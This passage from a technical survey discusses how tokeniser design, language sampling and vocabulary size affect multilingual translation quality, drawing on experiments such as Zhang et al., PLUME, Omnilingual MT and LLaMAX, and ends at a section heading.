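Many current tokenisers run BPE on bytes instead of characters. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, Cyrillic and Arabic letters generally take two, and most Chinese characters take three, as do characters in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. A Hindi character therefore starts as three tokens and needs two merges to become one (*BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, 2026), while a pair of English letters needs only one merge. If the training text contains too little Hindi for those merges, every Hindi character remains three tokens.

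Pre-tokenisation puts some scripts at a further disadvantage. Before BPE counts anything, most tokenisers cut the text into chunks, and BPE never joins tokens across a chunk boundary. The cuts usually fall at spaces and punctuation, but GPT-2's rule also treats the vowel signs of Devanagari and other Indian scripts as non-letters and cuts words at them, according to *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026). It cuts the Hindi greeting *namaste* into four chunks, so the word always takes at least four tokens.

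Velayuthan and Sarveswaran (2024), in *Egalitarian Language Representation in Language Models*, calculated the limit that such rules set. If every chunk became a single token, the average token would contain this many characters:

| Model whose rule is used | English | Tamil | Sinhala | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.26 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4, Llama 3 | 5.23 | 2.13 | 2.16 | 2.04 |
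| NLLB, mT5, Gemma 2 | 6.06 | 9.21 | 6.34 | 5.13 |

The rule that splits text before tokenisation limits how many characters a tokeniser can average per token, and neither a larger vocabulary nor more Tamil text can raise that limit. In a test using tokenisers trained on Tamil alone, each with a 5,000-token vocabulary, BPE reached at most 1.36 characters per token under GPT-2's rule, and two other methods did about as badly. When the text was split only at spaces, the three methods reached between 4.12 and 4.32.

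These figures describe text length, and the effect on a model's performance is less clear. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained language models that differed only in their tokenisers. Replacing GPT-4o's rule with GPT-2's made no measurable difference to average performance across 31 languages. But only three of the 31 (Hindi, Bengali and Tamil) use Indian scripts, so the average could hide some harm to them.

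### Evening out the text

Developers usually correct the imbalance by changing how much of each language they sample. In temperature sampling, they raise each language's share $p_i$ of the available text to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$, two languages with 99% and 1% of the text keep those shares. At $T=5$, the powers are $0.99^{0.2} = 0.998$ and $0.01^{0.2} = 0.398$, and dividing each by their sum, 1.396, gives shares of 71.5% and 28.5%. The larger language then has 2.5 times as much text as the smaller one, down from 99 times. The Basque pair in the earlier example would rank alongside English pairs that occur once in about 2,500, rather than once in 99,000. As $T$ grows further, the shares approach equality.

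*No Language Left Behind* (2022) used a sampling temperature of $T=5$ for its tokeniser, which covers more than 200 languages. Chinese has so many characters that this still left too many unknown tokens in Cantonese and in both written forms of Mandarin, so the developers sampled these three a further five times as often. Developers also use the same formula to sample the text that trains the model. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) applies it to a collection for Southeast Asia in which English would otherwise have made up 94.3% of the text.

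*UniMax* (2023) found that a higher temperature moved vocabulary entries towards languages such as Arabic, Greek, Hindi, Korean and Thai. At a low temperature, the extra entries went to rare words in a few large languages.

A recent tokeniser from Meta weights languages almost equally. Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, gave equal weight to the 126 languages with the most text and repeated text from the others up to 100 times. They also raised the weight of Greek and Korean by hand and rewrote the pre-tokenisation rule, which turned out to be the main obstacle for several languages. On the same sentences in 200 languages, their tokeniser averaged 44 tokens per sentence, compared with 79 for Llama 3's. They had also doubled the vocabulary to 256,000, so the gain doesn't come from the sampling alone.

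### How much imbalance translation can tolerate

In *How Robust is Neural Machine Translation to Language Imbalance*, Zhang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2022) ran the main test of how the imbalance affects translation. They paired English with four languages that share its alphabet (Tagalog, Icelandic, Danish and Indonesian) and three that do not (Tamil, Greek and Chinese). For each pair, they trained tokenisers on 2 million sentences and varied the English share across nine values: 0%, 0.001%, 0.1%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 99.9%, 99.999% and 100%.

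Every vocabulary had 5,000 tokens. They kept it this small to make the two languages compete, and because a 256,000-token vocabulary shared by 101 languages has only about 2,500 tokens per language. They then trained a separate Transformer for each of the 14 directions into and out of English. Within each direction, they used the same translated sentences and changed only the tokeniser. They measured translation quality in spBLEU and averaged the scores over three runs.

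Scores hardly changed for the languages in the Latin alphabet. Translation into Icelandic and Danish got worse only when English reached 99.999%, which left 20 sentences of the other language out of 2 million. Even then, translation from Icelandic and Danish into English did not get worse. Translation into languages in other scripts got worse at lower shares of English, at 90% for Chinese and 99.9% for Greek. Translation into Tamil also got worse at 99.9%, but its best score at any setting was 1.9, so the output was useless with every tokeniser. The Tamil model was trained on only 97,000 sentence pairs.

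Reducing the English share to zero did little damage, because English turns up in other languages' text. English letters made up 3.6% of the characters in the Tamil collection and 2.6% in the Chinese one, and the Chinese text contained enough English to supply the letters and some common pieces. When Zhang and colleagues removed these letters from the Chinese text and repeated the test with English at 0.001%, the English-to-Chinese score fell from 17.7 to 0.2 and the Chinese-to-English score fell from 25.5 to 0.1.

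Danish and Icelandic probably benefited from English in a similar way, since a tokeniser trained on English already has most of their letters. Basque was not in the experiment, but it has hardly any letters that English lacks. Giving Basque a small share of the tokeniser's training text is therefore unlikely to ruin Basque translation by itself, though the tokeniser could still split Basque words badly.

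The results moderately support balancing the languages in the text. Twelve of the 14 directions had their best score when English made up between 10% and 90% of the text, and the correlation between balance and score averaged 0.38. With a larger vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the drop for non-Latin scripts came at higher shares of English. It came at 99.9% English instead of 90% for Chinese, and at 99.99% for Greek and Tamil.

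### Two warning signs, and what bytes change

Zhang and colleagues found two measures that developers can use to predict poor translation before training a model. One is the percentage of unknown tokens. The other is the number of tokens in a sentence divided by its number of characters, which reaches 1 when the tokeniser splits everything into single characters. Poor translation was likely when a language had more than about 3.7% unknown tokens or a ratio above about 0.87.

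When translation into Icelandic, Danish and Chinese got worse, unknown tokens made up 3.9% of the text for Icelandic, 4.3% for Danish and 10.2% for Chinese. Greek had almost no unknown tokens, but its ratio was 0.89. The thresholds come from the same experiments they describe, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

Byte fallback, which breaks a missing character into its bytes, removes unknown tokens, but scores for Chinese, Greek and Tamil still began to fall at the same English shares as before. The drops for Icelandic and Danish were larger than without byte fallback, although neither language had any unknown tokens left or was split almost into single characters. For translation into English, byte fallback reduced the drop for Chinese but made it worse for Greek. It keeps the text complete, but the model still has to learn to read and write characters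 as sequences of bytes.

Another experiment suggests how much each script needs beyond its basic characters. Zhang and colleagues took the tokenisers trained only on English and added the other language's characters as single tokens:

| Direction | English-only tokeniser | With characters added | Best at any English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 0.6 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| Chinese to English | 1.5 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
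| English to Greek | 0.3 | 18.6 | 35.1 |
| Greek to English | 2.7 | 18.5 | 36.7 |

Having the characters in the vocabulary was enough for Chinese, probably because a single Chinese character is often a word. With characters alone, Greek recovered only about half of its best score. It also needed longer pieces, which the tokeniser learns only if Greek makes up a reasonable share of its training text.

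Tokenisers that run BPE on bytes from the start can merge bytes into characters and words, unlike the fallback that Zhang and colleagues tested. Like the fallback, they have no unknown tokens, so counting unknown tokens doesn't measure how well they handle a language. The ratio of tokens to characters is still informative, and can exceed 1.

### Why the model's text matters more than the tokeniser's

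In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained one model for all 14 directions, with a shared vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. They varied one language's share of the tokeniser's text at a time, from 0.001% to 90%, and divided the rest equally among the other seven. Cutting Icelandic or English to 0.001% made almost no difference. Tamil and Chinese lost quality quickly once their share fell below an equal split of 12.5%, while the other languages stayed stable. The two warning signs were less reliable here, since Tamil got worse at 1% without triggering either.

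They then compared the effect of sampling for the tokeniser with that of sampling for the model. In the first three rows of this table, the model's text stays at $T=5$, and in the last three, the languages have equal shares of the tokeniser's text. The two rows with a score of 31.3 are the same system.

| Text that varies | Sampling | Average spBLEU | English to Tagalog | English to Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
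| Tokeniser's | Equal shares | 31.3 | 27.9 | 8.7 |
| Tokeniser's | $T=3.3$ | 30.9 | 26.6 | 7.6 |
| Tokeniser's | $T=1$ | 31.2 | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Model's | Equal shares | 29.9 | 26.9 | 6.9 |
| Model's | $T=5$ | 31.3 | 27.9 | 8.7 |
| Model's | $T=1$ | 30.7 | 16.9 | 3.4 |

Changing the tokeniser's training text moved the average score by at most 0.4 points, compared with up to 1.4 for changing the model's training text. The smaller change may be chance, since each setting had only one run. The averages understate the effect on the languages with the least translated text. With proportional sampling for the model, the score for translation into Tagalog fell by 11 points and the score into Tamil fell by more than half. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019) reports a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on a much larger translation model. Differences between tokeniser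 temperatures were small, with gains at higher temperatures for languages such as Mongolian, Zulu and Uzbek, while changes to how the model's data was sampled had much larger effects.

Keeping languages as balanced as possible in the text used to train the tokeniser, as Zhang and colleagues advise, may not be a good general rule. Meister and colleagues later measured how many bits their language models needed to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better. Leaving a language out of the tokeniser's text made the result worse for all 31 languages. But giving 30 of them equal weight, while keeping English's share fixed, also made it worse on average for the 15 with the least text, in all five comparisons. They also tried giving the largest shares to the languages with the least text. Tamil got the largest share and its result worsened the most, by 0.27 bits per byte, even though its text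 needed only 38% as many tokens per word as before.

About half of the damage to Tamil disappeared when the model saw each training document only once, instead of two or three times. Meister and colleagues suspect that longer, more specialised tokens appear in fewer contexts, and that repeating those contexts leads the model to memorise them. Tokens that were rare in training accounted for at most 14% of the loss, so a shortage of examples for the new entries explains little of it. *Latent Core Tokenizer* also found that low-resource languages gained little from a more even division of the vocabulary. According to *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025), balancing also makes tokenised text longer in the larger languages.

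Neither Meister and colleagues nor *Latent Core Tokenizer* tested translation, so they do not overturn Zhang's results. Together, the experiments show that a language needs enough of the tokeniser's training text to cover its characters and common pieces. Beyond that, a larger share helps only if the model has enough training text in the language to learn to use the additional entries.

### A separate vocabulary for each group of languages

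Developers can use several separate counts instead of adjusting one. Chung and colleagues first trained a small vocabulary for each of 104 languages and grouped the languages whose vocabularies had the most tokens in common. They then trained one vocabulary for each of eight groups and combined them into a list of 488,000 tokens. A group received more entries if it had many languages with few tokens in common. Japanese and English no longer drew on the same limited number of merges, but Japanese still shared entries with Chinese and Korean.

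This raised the average score from 55.6 to 58.5 on answering questions and from 61.7 to 64.5 on finding names in text, compared with a single joint vocabulary of the same size. Unknown tokens fell from 0.2% to 0.025%. Full separation, with a vocabulary built from 104 separate ones, scored 55.5 on the questions, about the same as the joint vocabulary. The models were built for understanding text, so these results don't show that translation would improve too.

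The largest gains went to languages with little text or a less common script. Scores for finding names rose from 32.9 to 61.8 in Urdu and from 64.7 to 72.2 in Swahili, and the Swahili word *lazima* became a single token. Basque fell slightly, from 54.5 to 53.1. The method had grouped it with Spanish, Catalan, Galician, Portuguese and Italian because their vocabularies overlapped in Wikipedia text, although Basque is unrelated to them. Its text was therefore still counted together with that of much larger languages.

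### What current tokenisers provide

*Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compared seven tokenisers released between 2019 and 2025, with vocabularies of 50,000 to 262,000 tokens. It measured the average number of bytes per token in 2 megabytes of text from each of 100 languages. In Hindi, GPT-2 averaged 1.7 bytes per token, less than one character, while Google's Gemma 3 averaged 9.3. The gap was even larger in Khmer, where Gemma 3 averaged 5.7 times as many bytes per token as GPT-2. In English, newer tokenisers improved on GPT-2 by less than 10%. Most of the progress since 2019 has therefore been in languages that GPT-2 handled poorly.

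A lack of Hindi text and the pre-tokenisation rule both held GPT-2 back on Hindi. The lack of text mattered more, since the rule would have allowed about 1.56 characters, or roughly 4 bytes, per token. But because of that limit, no amount of Hindi text would have brought GPT-2 near Gemma 3.

Vocabulary size explains only part of the differences between the newer tokenisers. Gemma 3, with 262,000 tokens, averaged 4.30 bytes per token across the languages, and OpenAI's gpt-oss averaged 4.25 with 200,000. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged only 3.19 with 164,000, because it concentrates on Chinese. Its tokeniser used 42,000 different tokens on the Chinese sample, compared with 6,500 for GPT-2. Gemma 3's vocabulary is about five times as large as GPT-2's, but an average language used less than twice as many of its tokens, about 14,000 (5.3% of the vocabulary) compared with about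 8,400 (16.8%).

Gubler warns against using these figures to compare languages. A Hindi character takes three times as many bytes as an English letter, so a token with many bytes may still contain few characters. The benchmark also uses only one sample per language and does not measure how well any model performs. Token parity suits such comparisons better, and by that measure large gaps remained in 2026, as Serval's results for Khmer show.

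## What happens to translation when only the vocabulary size changes

The effect of vocabulary size can be tested by training the same model more than once on the same languages and text and changing only the tokeniser. Comparing the scores of different languages within one model is a poor test, because the languages differ in their training text as well as in their share of the vocabulary. Few researchers have run the controlled test on a large scale, because each training run is expensive. The three largest tests covered between nine and more than a thousand languages, with vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Average scores rose with the larger vocabulary in all three, by anything from less than 1% to 26%.

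### From 32,000 to 64,000 tokens for 103 languages

The earliest of these tests is now mainly of historical interest. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* describes a model that Google researchers trained in 2019 to translate between English and 102 other languages. The training data contained 25 billion sentence pairs, from about 35,000 for the smallest language to 2 billion for the largest. The researchers trained the model with 32,000 tokens and with 64,000, and kept the other settings the same. They reported average BLEU for the 25 languages with the most data, the 52 in the middle and the 25 with the least:

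| Direction | Vocabulary | 25 largest | 52 medium | 25 smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English | 32,000 | 27.69 | 16.84 | 12.90 |
| | 64,000 | 28.03 | 16.91 | 12.75 |
| Into English | 32,000 | 33.24 | 29.40 | 26.18 |
| | 64,000 | 33.85 | 30.25 | 26.96 |

The larger vocabulary improved translation into English by 0.6 to 0.9 points for all three groups. In translation from English, it helped the largest languages a little, made almost no difference to the medium ones and lowered the score of the smallest by 0.15, which may be chance. Corsican and Uzbek were among the languages that did better with the smaller vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Both have little text of their own but resemble a language with much more, as Corsican resembles Italian. The researchers attribute the better results to shorter pieces generalising better, which helps more when a language has few examples.

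Doubling the vocabulary more than doubled the room for longer pieces, because both vocabularies needed about 12,000 single characters to cover all the scripts. That left 20,000 entries for longer pieces in the smaller vocabulary (about 190 per language) and 52,000 in the larger one (about 500 per language).

Dividing the vocabulary more evenly between languages helped about as much as doubling it. The researchers compared two 64,000-token tokenisers, one trained on text in its original proportions and the other on a more even mix, sampled at a temperature of 5. The more even mix raised scores for translation into English by 0.03 points for the largest languages, 0.47 for the medium ones and 0.69 for the smallest. For translation from English, no group gained more than about 0.2. Making the same temperature change in the translation model's training text raised the average score for English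 into the smallest languages from 6.24 to 12.75.

### Three sizes of the same nine-language model

The PLUME models allow a closer comparison, because they were all trained on the same text and the largest vocabulary is eight times the size of the smallest. García Gilabert and colleagues trained them from scratch on 784 million sentence pairs with Catalan on one side, using the design of Google's Gemma 2B, a general language model with about 2 billion parameters. For all three vocabulary sizes, they trained the tokeniser on the same mix, sampling one million sentences from each Romance language and three million each from English, German and Basque so that the Romance languages would not dominate.

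| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fertility | 1.77 | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| Tokens in the training text | 54.7 billion | 46.8 billion | 44.6 billion |
| Parameters | 2.05 billion | 2.24 billion | 2.51 billion |
| Supervised BLEU, FLORES-200 | 30.44 | 30.81 | 30.72 |
| Supervised BLEU, NTREX | 28.46 | 28.78 | 28.87 |
| Zero-shot BLEU, FLORES-200 | 23.25 | 23.97 | 24.42 |
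| Zero-shot BLEU, NTREX | 23.03 | 23.53 | 23.81 |

In the 16 supervised directions, the model with the largest vocabulary scored at most 0.4 points higher than the one with the smallest, and COMET was the same for all three models. In the 56 zero-shot directions, BLEU rose with each increase in vocabulary size on both test sets, by a total of 1.17 points on FLORES-200 and 0.78 on NTREX. COMET rose by 0.01. On FLORES-200, the BLEU gain closed about a fifth of the gap to the largest NLLB model in the comparison, which scored 28.97.

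Six of the seven zero-shot directions out of German improved between the smallest and largest vocabularies, by 0.7 to 2.9 points, so the higher zero-shot average doesn't depend on a few unusual directions. German to English gained the most, while German to Galician lost 0.1. Each size was trained only once, but a rise with both increases in vocabulary size on two test sets is unlikely to be chance alone.

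Shorter text can't be the whole reason for the zero-shot gains. Increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens shortened the training text by 14% and added 0.72 BLEU on FLORES-200. Doubling the vocabulary to 256,000 shortened the text by only 5% but still added 0.45 BLEU.

The extra parameters are another possible cause, since the largest model has 22% more than the smallest, all of them in the embedding table. The NLLB models give a rough idea of the effect of size alone. Going from 600 million to 1.3 billion parameters raised NLLB's average by 1.78 points in PLUME's 16 supervised directions and by 1.44 in the other 56. In PLUME, a much smaller increase in parameters coincided with almost as large a gain in the 56 directions and hardly any in the supervised ones, which does not look like a general effect of model size. The comparison is imperfect because none of these directions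 was zero-shot for NLLB.

A zero-shot translation has to combine two skills that the model learned separately. For German to English, PLUME learned to read German from German–Catalan pairs and to write English from Catalan–English pairs. It can translate well only if it can write English from its internal representation of a German sentence, even though it has only seen German translated into Catalan. Supervised directions don't require this, so better representations could raise zero-shot scores alone. García Gilabert and colleagues suggest that in a small vocabulary each token serves more languages and meanings, which makes it harder to learn representations that work across languages. They also found that zero-shot scores were higher for language pairs with more vocabulary overlap, most clearly with the smallest vocabulary.

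Two further experiments on the same models bear on this explanation. In one, García Gilabert and colleagues removed the tag that names the source language, so the model had to identify the language from the text. BLEU fell by an average of 9.0% with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 8.9% with 128,000 and 8.3% with 256,000. They suggest the smaller loss may mean that a larger vocabulary represents the source language better. But the averages are close, and the results for individual languages vary too much to show a trend. When the source was French, for example, BLEU fell by 13% with the smallest vocabulary and 18% with the largest.

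In the other experiment, they switched off attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, until a translation direction had lost as much as 2 BLEU points. Across 15 directions, they could switch off 42% of the heads with the smallest vocabulary, 49% with the middle one and 65% with the largest. One possible reason is that a model with shorter pieces needs more of its heads to assemble them into words. The experiment didn't test that directly, and some of the freed heads may have had other uses.

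### Doubling the vocabulary of Llama 3

Much larger gains came from a model whose original vocabulary was unsuited to most of its languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that translates from more than 1,600 languages. Meta built it on Llama 3, a general language model whose 128,000-token vocabulary officially supports eight languages.

They kept every entry in this vocabulary and extended it to 256,000 by continuing BPE from the old tokeniser's cuts on text from about 1,500 languages. They followed the method of Janeiro and colleagues for balancing the languages and for the new rule that splits text into words. The frequent pairs left to merge are mostly where the old tokeniser splits words into small pieces, so the new entries tend to go to the languages it served worst. On sentences in 212 languages, the average number of tokens per sentence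 fell from 80.7 to 44.8.

A new token has no trained embedding. To give it a starting point, they cut it with the old tokeniser and averaged the embeddings of the pieces:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of old tokens that make up the new one, and $e_1$ to $e_k$ are their embeddings. If the old tokeniser cut *etxean* (in the house) into *etxe*+*an*, the new token *etxean* would start halfway between those two. An average does not depend on order, so a token made of the same pieces in reverse order would start in the same place, and training has to separate them. For their main models, the developers therefore trained only the embeddings and the output step for the first 10,000 steps, then trained the whole network.

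To measure the effect of the new tokeniser, they continued training a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters for 30,000 steps, once with each vocabulary, using the same data mixture and settings. They scored the results in chrF++ and grouped the languages by their number of translated documents, most of which were single sentences. High-resource languages had more than 50 million documents, medium-resource languages 1 to 50 million, low-resource languages 40,000 to 1 million, and very low-resource languages 1,000 to 40,000.

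| Direction | Resource level | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens | Gain in points | Gain in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English | High | 39.01 | 41.19 | 2.18 | 6 |
| | Medium | 16.95 | 23.16 | 6.21 | 37 |
| | Low | 12.23 | 16.70 | 4.47 | 37 |
| | Very low | 12.65 | 15.45 | 2.80 | 22 |
| | All | 17.80 | 22.50 | 4.70 | 26 |
| Into English | High | 54.06 | 54.79 | 0.73 | 1 |
| | Medium | 35.33 | 39.13 | 3.80 | 11 |
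| | Low | 31.00 | 33.64 | 2.64 | 9 |
| | Very low | 31.51 | 33.06 | 1.55 | 5 |
| | All | 35.92 | 38.67 | 2.75 | 8 |

Every group improved in both directions, and the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages narrowed. For translation from English, the gap fell from 26.8 points to 24.5, and the low-resource average rose from 31% to 41% of the high-resource average. For translation into English, the gap fell from 23.1 points to 21.2, and the proportion rose from 57% to 61%. Over 90% of the gap in points remained in each direction.

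Medium-resource languages gained the most. In translation from English, they came 4 points closer to the high-resource languages, while the very low-resource group came only 0.6 points closer. The medium group's lead over the low-resource group grew from 4.7 to 6.5 points. This fits the evidence from tokeniser training that extra vocabulary entries help only if the model has enough text to learn them.

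Scores for translation into English are the safer measure of the gap, because scores in different output languages aren't directly comparable. Percentage gains also look large when the starting score is low. A rise from 12.23 to 16.70 is a real improvement, but a translation that scores 16.70 still has little in common with its reference.

### Why writing a language gained more than reading it

In the Omnilingual MT test, translation from English improved more than translation into English for all four groups. Alastruey and colleagues use the term "generation bottleneck" for the general problem that earlier models could often interpret a language with little training text but could not write it reliably.

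As in single-pair models, neighbouring words help the model interpret a badly split one. When a multilingual model translates from a low-resource language into English, it also benefits from words and structures learned from related languages, and from having been trained to produce English on the data for every other language. Training to produce Hindi or French helps much less with producing a low-resource language.

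The Google researchers measured this difference by training separate models for the two directions. For the 25 smallest languages, the model that translated all 102 languages into English averaged 30.56 BLEU, compared with 21.63 for systems trained on one language pair each. The model that translated from English into all 102 averaged 12.98, compared with 11.72 for the single-pair systems. Training the languages together therefore added about 9 points when translating from the smallest languages, but little more than 1 when translating into them. The researchers explain that translating into English is one task with many kinds of input, while translating from English is a separate task for each language.

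Splitting words into more tokens makes them harder to generate. If a model chose each token correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would generate a six-token word correctly 74% of the time and a three-token word 86% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real mistakes aren't independent and longer tokens may be harder to choose.

This argument seems to conflict with two earlier results. The Google model improved more when translating into English than out of it, and models trained on one language pair with little data did best with small units in the target language. The starting vocabulary probably explains the difference. Google's smaller vocabulary already contained whole characters for every script, so the added entries were longer pieces, some of them too rare to learn well in the smallest languages. Llama 3 splits many scripts into bytes.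 When Janeiro and colleagues extended its vocabulary for 200 languages, the number of tokens fell by a factor of more than six for Shan, Santali and Dzongkha, three Asian languages whose scripts are either their own or rarely used. Moving from bytes to characters and common syllables makes the output much shorter, and the new tokens are still frequent in the language.

Results for Santali and Bodo, another Indian language, provide some support for this. Both languages have little available text, but Bodo is written in Devanagari, which most tokenisers already cover because Hindi uses it. According to *Efficient Continual Pre-training of LLMs for Low-resource Languages* (2024), adding tokens to a language model brought a further gain for Santali but not for Bodo.

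In PLUME, where no language started out split into bytes, the benefit of a larger vocabulary differed only slightly between translation directions. On FLORES-200, the model with the largest vocabulary scored an average of 0.44 BLEU above the one with the smallest when translating from Catalan into the other eight languages, and about 0.12 above it when translating into Catalan. French accounted for much of the gain in translation from Catalan, so these averages are weak evidence of a general pattern.

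### What else changed along with the size

None of the three tests changed only the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary always adds parameters. It can also change how much text a model is trained on, because developers fill each training step with a fixed number of tokens. If sentences take fewer tokens, each step contains more sentences.

| | Google's 2019 model | PLUME | Omnilingual MT test |
|---|---|---|---|
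| Vocabulary | 32,000 to 64,000 | 32,000 to 256,000 | 128,000 to 256,000 |
| Length of training | Same number of steps | One pass over the same text | Same number of steps |
| Text seen with the larger vocabulary | More | The same | Up to about 1.8 times as much |
| Parameters added | About 33 million per table | 459 million | About 262 million |
| Other changes to the tokeniser | None | None | New word-splitting rule, better-balanced text |

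The amount of training text matters most for Omnilingual MT. Both models trained for 30,000 steps on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, with short documents packed together. At 44.8 tokens per sentence instead of 80.7, the same number of steps covers 1.8 times as many sentences. The actual increase was probably smaller, because much of the training mixture was English or other text that Llama 3 already split efficiently. Still, the languages whose text shrank most also had the largest increase in training text. A developer with a fixed budget gets this benefit anyway, and Alastruey and colleagues list faster training among their tokeniser's advantages. But the test doesn't show how much of the 26% gain came from better units and how much from more text.

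PLUME avoids this problem because each model went through the training text once. The model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens finished in about 555,000 steps and the one with 32,000 in about 658,000, so the larger vocabulary did at least as well with 16% fewer updates. The Google model's results are biased in the same direction as Omnilingual MT's, since every batch contained 4 million tokens whatever the vocabulary, and those tokens covered more text when the vocabulary was larger. The gains were so small that a little extra text might explain them.

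The extra parameters probably explain less of the gain for low-resource languages. When the Google researchers enlarged their model from 400 million to 1.3 billion parameters by adding layers, the average score for translation from English rose from 28.03 to 29.46 for the largest languages but fell from 12.75 to 12.52 for the smallest. Using both more layers and wider ones lowered the average for the smallest languages to 11.14. This evidence is indirect, because parameters in an embedding table work differently from those in the layers, but it gives no reason to think that size alone would produce the one-third rise in low-resource scores seen in Omnilingual MT.

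Omnilingual MT also changed the choice of tokens along with the vocabulary size. Its larger vocabulary was built from balanced text in 1,500 languages and the smaller one from Llama 3's very different mix, and the two used different word-splitting rules. A new vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, built from the balanced text with the new rule, might have produced part of the gain. Without that comparison, the result is best read as the effect of replacing an unsuitable tokeniser with a larger and more suitable one.

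All these gains also depended on substantial training. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMAX*, added tokens for Romanian or Bengali to Llama 2, an earlier Meta model with 32,000 tokens, and then trained it on only 10,000 sentence pairs from English:

| Tokens added | Romanian: fertility | Romanian: spBLEU | Bengali: fertility | Bengali: spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 32.50 | 8.62 | 20.12 |
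| 100 | 2.19 | 28.75 | 4.96 | 14.02 |
| 800 | 2.02 | 27.78 | 3.21 | 10.18 |
| 1,600 | 1.93 | 26.40 | 2.78 | 1.82 |
| 51,200 | 1.45 | 17.79 | 1.70 | 1.14 |

Adding 100 new tokens almost halved the number of tokens needed for Bengali text, but lowered the translation score by 6 points. The model could already write Bengali in small pieces, and the new tokens replaced the most common sequences of those pieces with entries it had hardly been trained on. With 1,600 new tokens, it could no longer produce usable Bengali. Lu and colleagues concluded that Llama's original vocabulary was the most economical choice for 102 languages, and they kept it for a much longer training run with both single-language and translated text. They didn't test the larger vocabularies at that length, so their result only shows that new tokens perform badly at first. The later Omnilingual MT test shows that enough training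 can overcome this.

### Why shared vocabularies can be so much larger

Translation models for one language pair often do best with 8,000 tokens or fewer, and sometimes with a few hundred merges. Multilingual models seem to contradict this by improving up to 256,000. Most of the contradiction disappears when the vocabulary is divided by the number of languages:

| Vocabulary | Languages | Tokens per language |
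|---|---|---|
| Google's 2019 model, 32,000 | 103 | 310 |
| Google's 2019 model, 64,000 | 103 | 620 |
| Omnilingual MT, 256,000 | About 1,500 | 170 |
| FLORES-101 scoring tokeniser, 256,000 | 101 | 2,500 |
| PLUME, 32,000 | 9 | 3,600 |
| PLUME, 128,000 | 9 | 14,200 |
| PLUME, 256,000 | 9 | 28,400 |

A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens for 101 languages is therefore comparable to a small vocabulary for one language. Google's change from 32,000 to 64,000 raised the average per language from about 300 tokens to 600. Single-pair models with a reasonable amount of data also improve over that range. Unsurprisingly, languages with hundreds of millions of sentence pairs gained from the change and some of the smallest did not.

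PLUME, by contrast, has about 3,600 tokens per language even in its smallest vocabulary, and its largest gives each language more than most single-pair systems would. But each of its eight language pairs has at least 19 million sentence pairs, including those with one machine-written side. In the single-pair experiments, vocabulary size mattered little once there were several million sentence pairs. PLUME's supervised scores, which are almost level across vocabulary sizes, are consistent with that. Only its zero-shot gains could not have been found in a single-pair experiment. Each of the 256,000 tokens in its largest vocabulary also occurs an average of 174,000 times in its text. Some tokens are far rarer, but a shortage of examples is much less of a danger than in a model with 50,000 sentence pairs.

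These divisions are only rough, because languages share entries and don't receive equal shares. A language can use far more of the vocabulary than its equal share, as Gubler's figures for Gemma 3 showed. Aliane, Semmar and Aliane (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Neural Machine Translation via Corpus-Driven Vocabulary Pruning*, took the opposite approach and cut the vocabularies of three multilingual models down to English and Arabic. They tokenised 150,000 sentence pairs and kept only the tokens that appeared, along with a few special ones. This reduced vocabularies of more than 128,000 tokens to between about 10,000 and 26,000.

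One of the trimmed models, M2M100, was then trained on 200,000 English–Arabic pairs from United Nations documents. On a test from the same collection, it scored lower than a dedicated English–Arabic system on BLEU, at 42.04 to 44.59, but higher on COMET, at 0.87 to 0.79. For this one pair, the model didn't need most of its vocabulary. But the final training used the same kind of text as the test, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the deletion. The sample also missed rare tokens, including some that other Arabic text would need.

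With little data, a multilingual model can still translate better with a small vocabulary. Sannigrahi and Bawden (2023), in *Investigating Lexical Sharing in Multilingual Machine Translation for Indian Languages*, trained models to translate Hindi, Nepali and Gujarati into English with vocabularies of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Hindi had 1.3 million sentence pairs, Nepali 115,000 and Gujarati 70,000. Among the subword vocabularies, Hindi scored highest with 32,000 tokens (15.32 BLEU, averaged over three runs, as are all the scores here), while Nepali and Gujarati scored highest with 4,000 (12.52 and 11.82).

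Those best scores came at different sampling temperatures, and the effect of vocabulary size varied with temperature. At 1.8, the highest of the three temperatures, going from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered Nepali's score by 1.2 points and Gujarati's by 0.8. At 1.2, where the two languages made up less of the training text, both scored slightly higher with 32,000 tokens. A higher temperature shows the model the same few Nepali and Gujarati sentences more often, and the longer tokens of a large vocabulary may make those sentences easier to memorise, as Meister and colleagues suspected in their language models. The best vocabulary size for a low-resource language may therefore depend on both how much text there is and how often the model sees it.

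## Whether sharing subwords between languages helps translation

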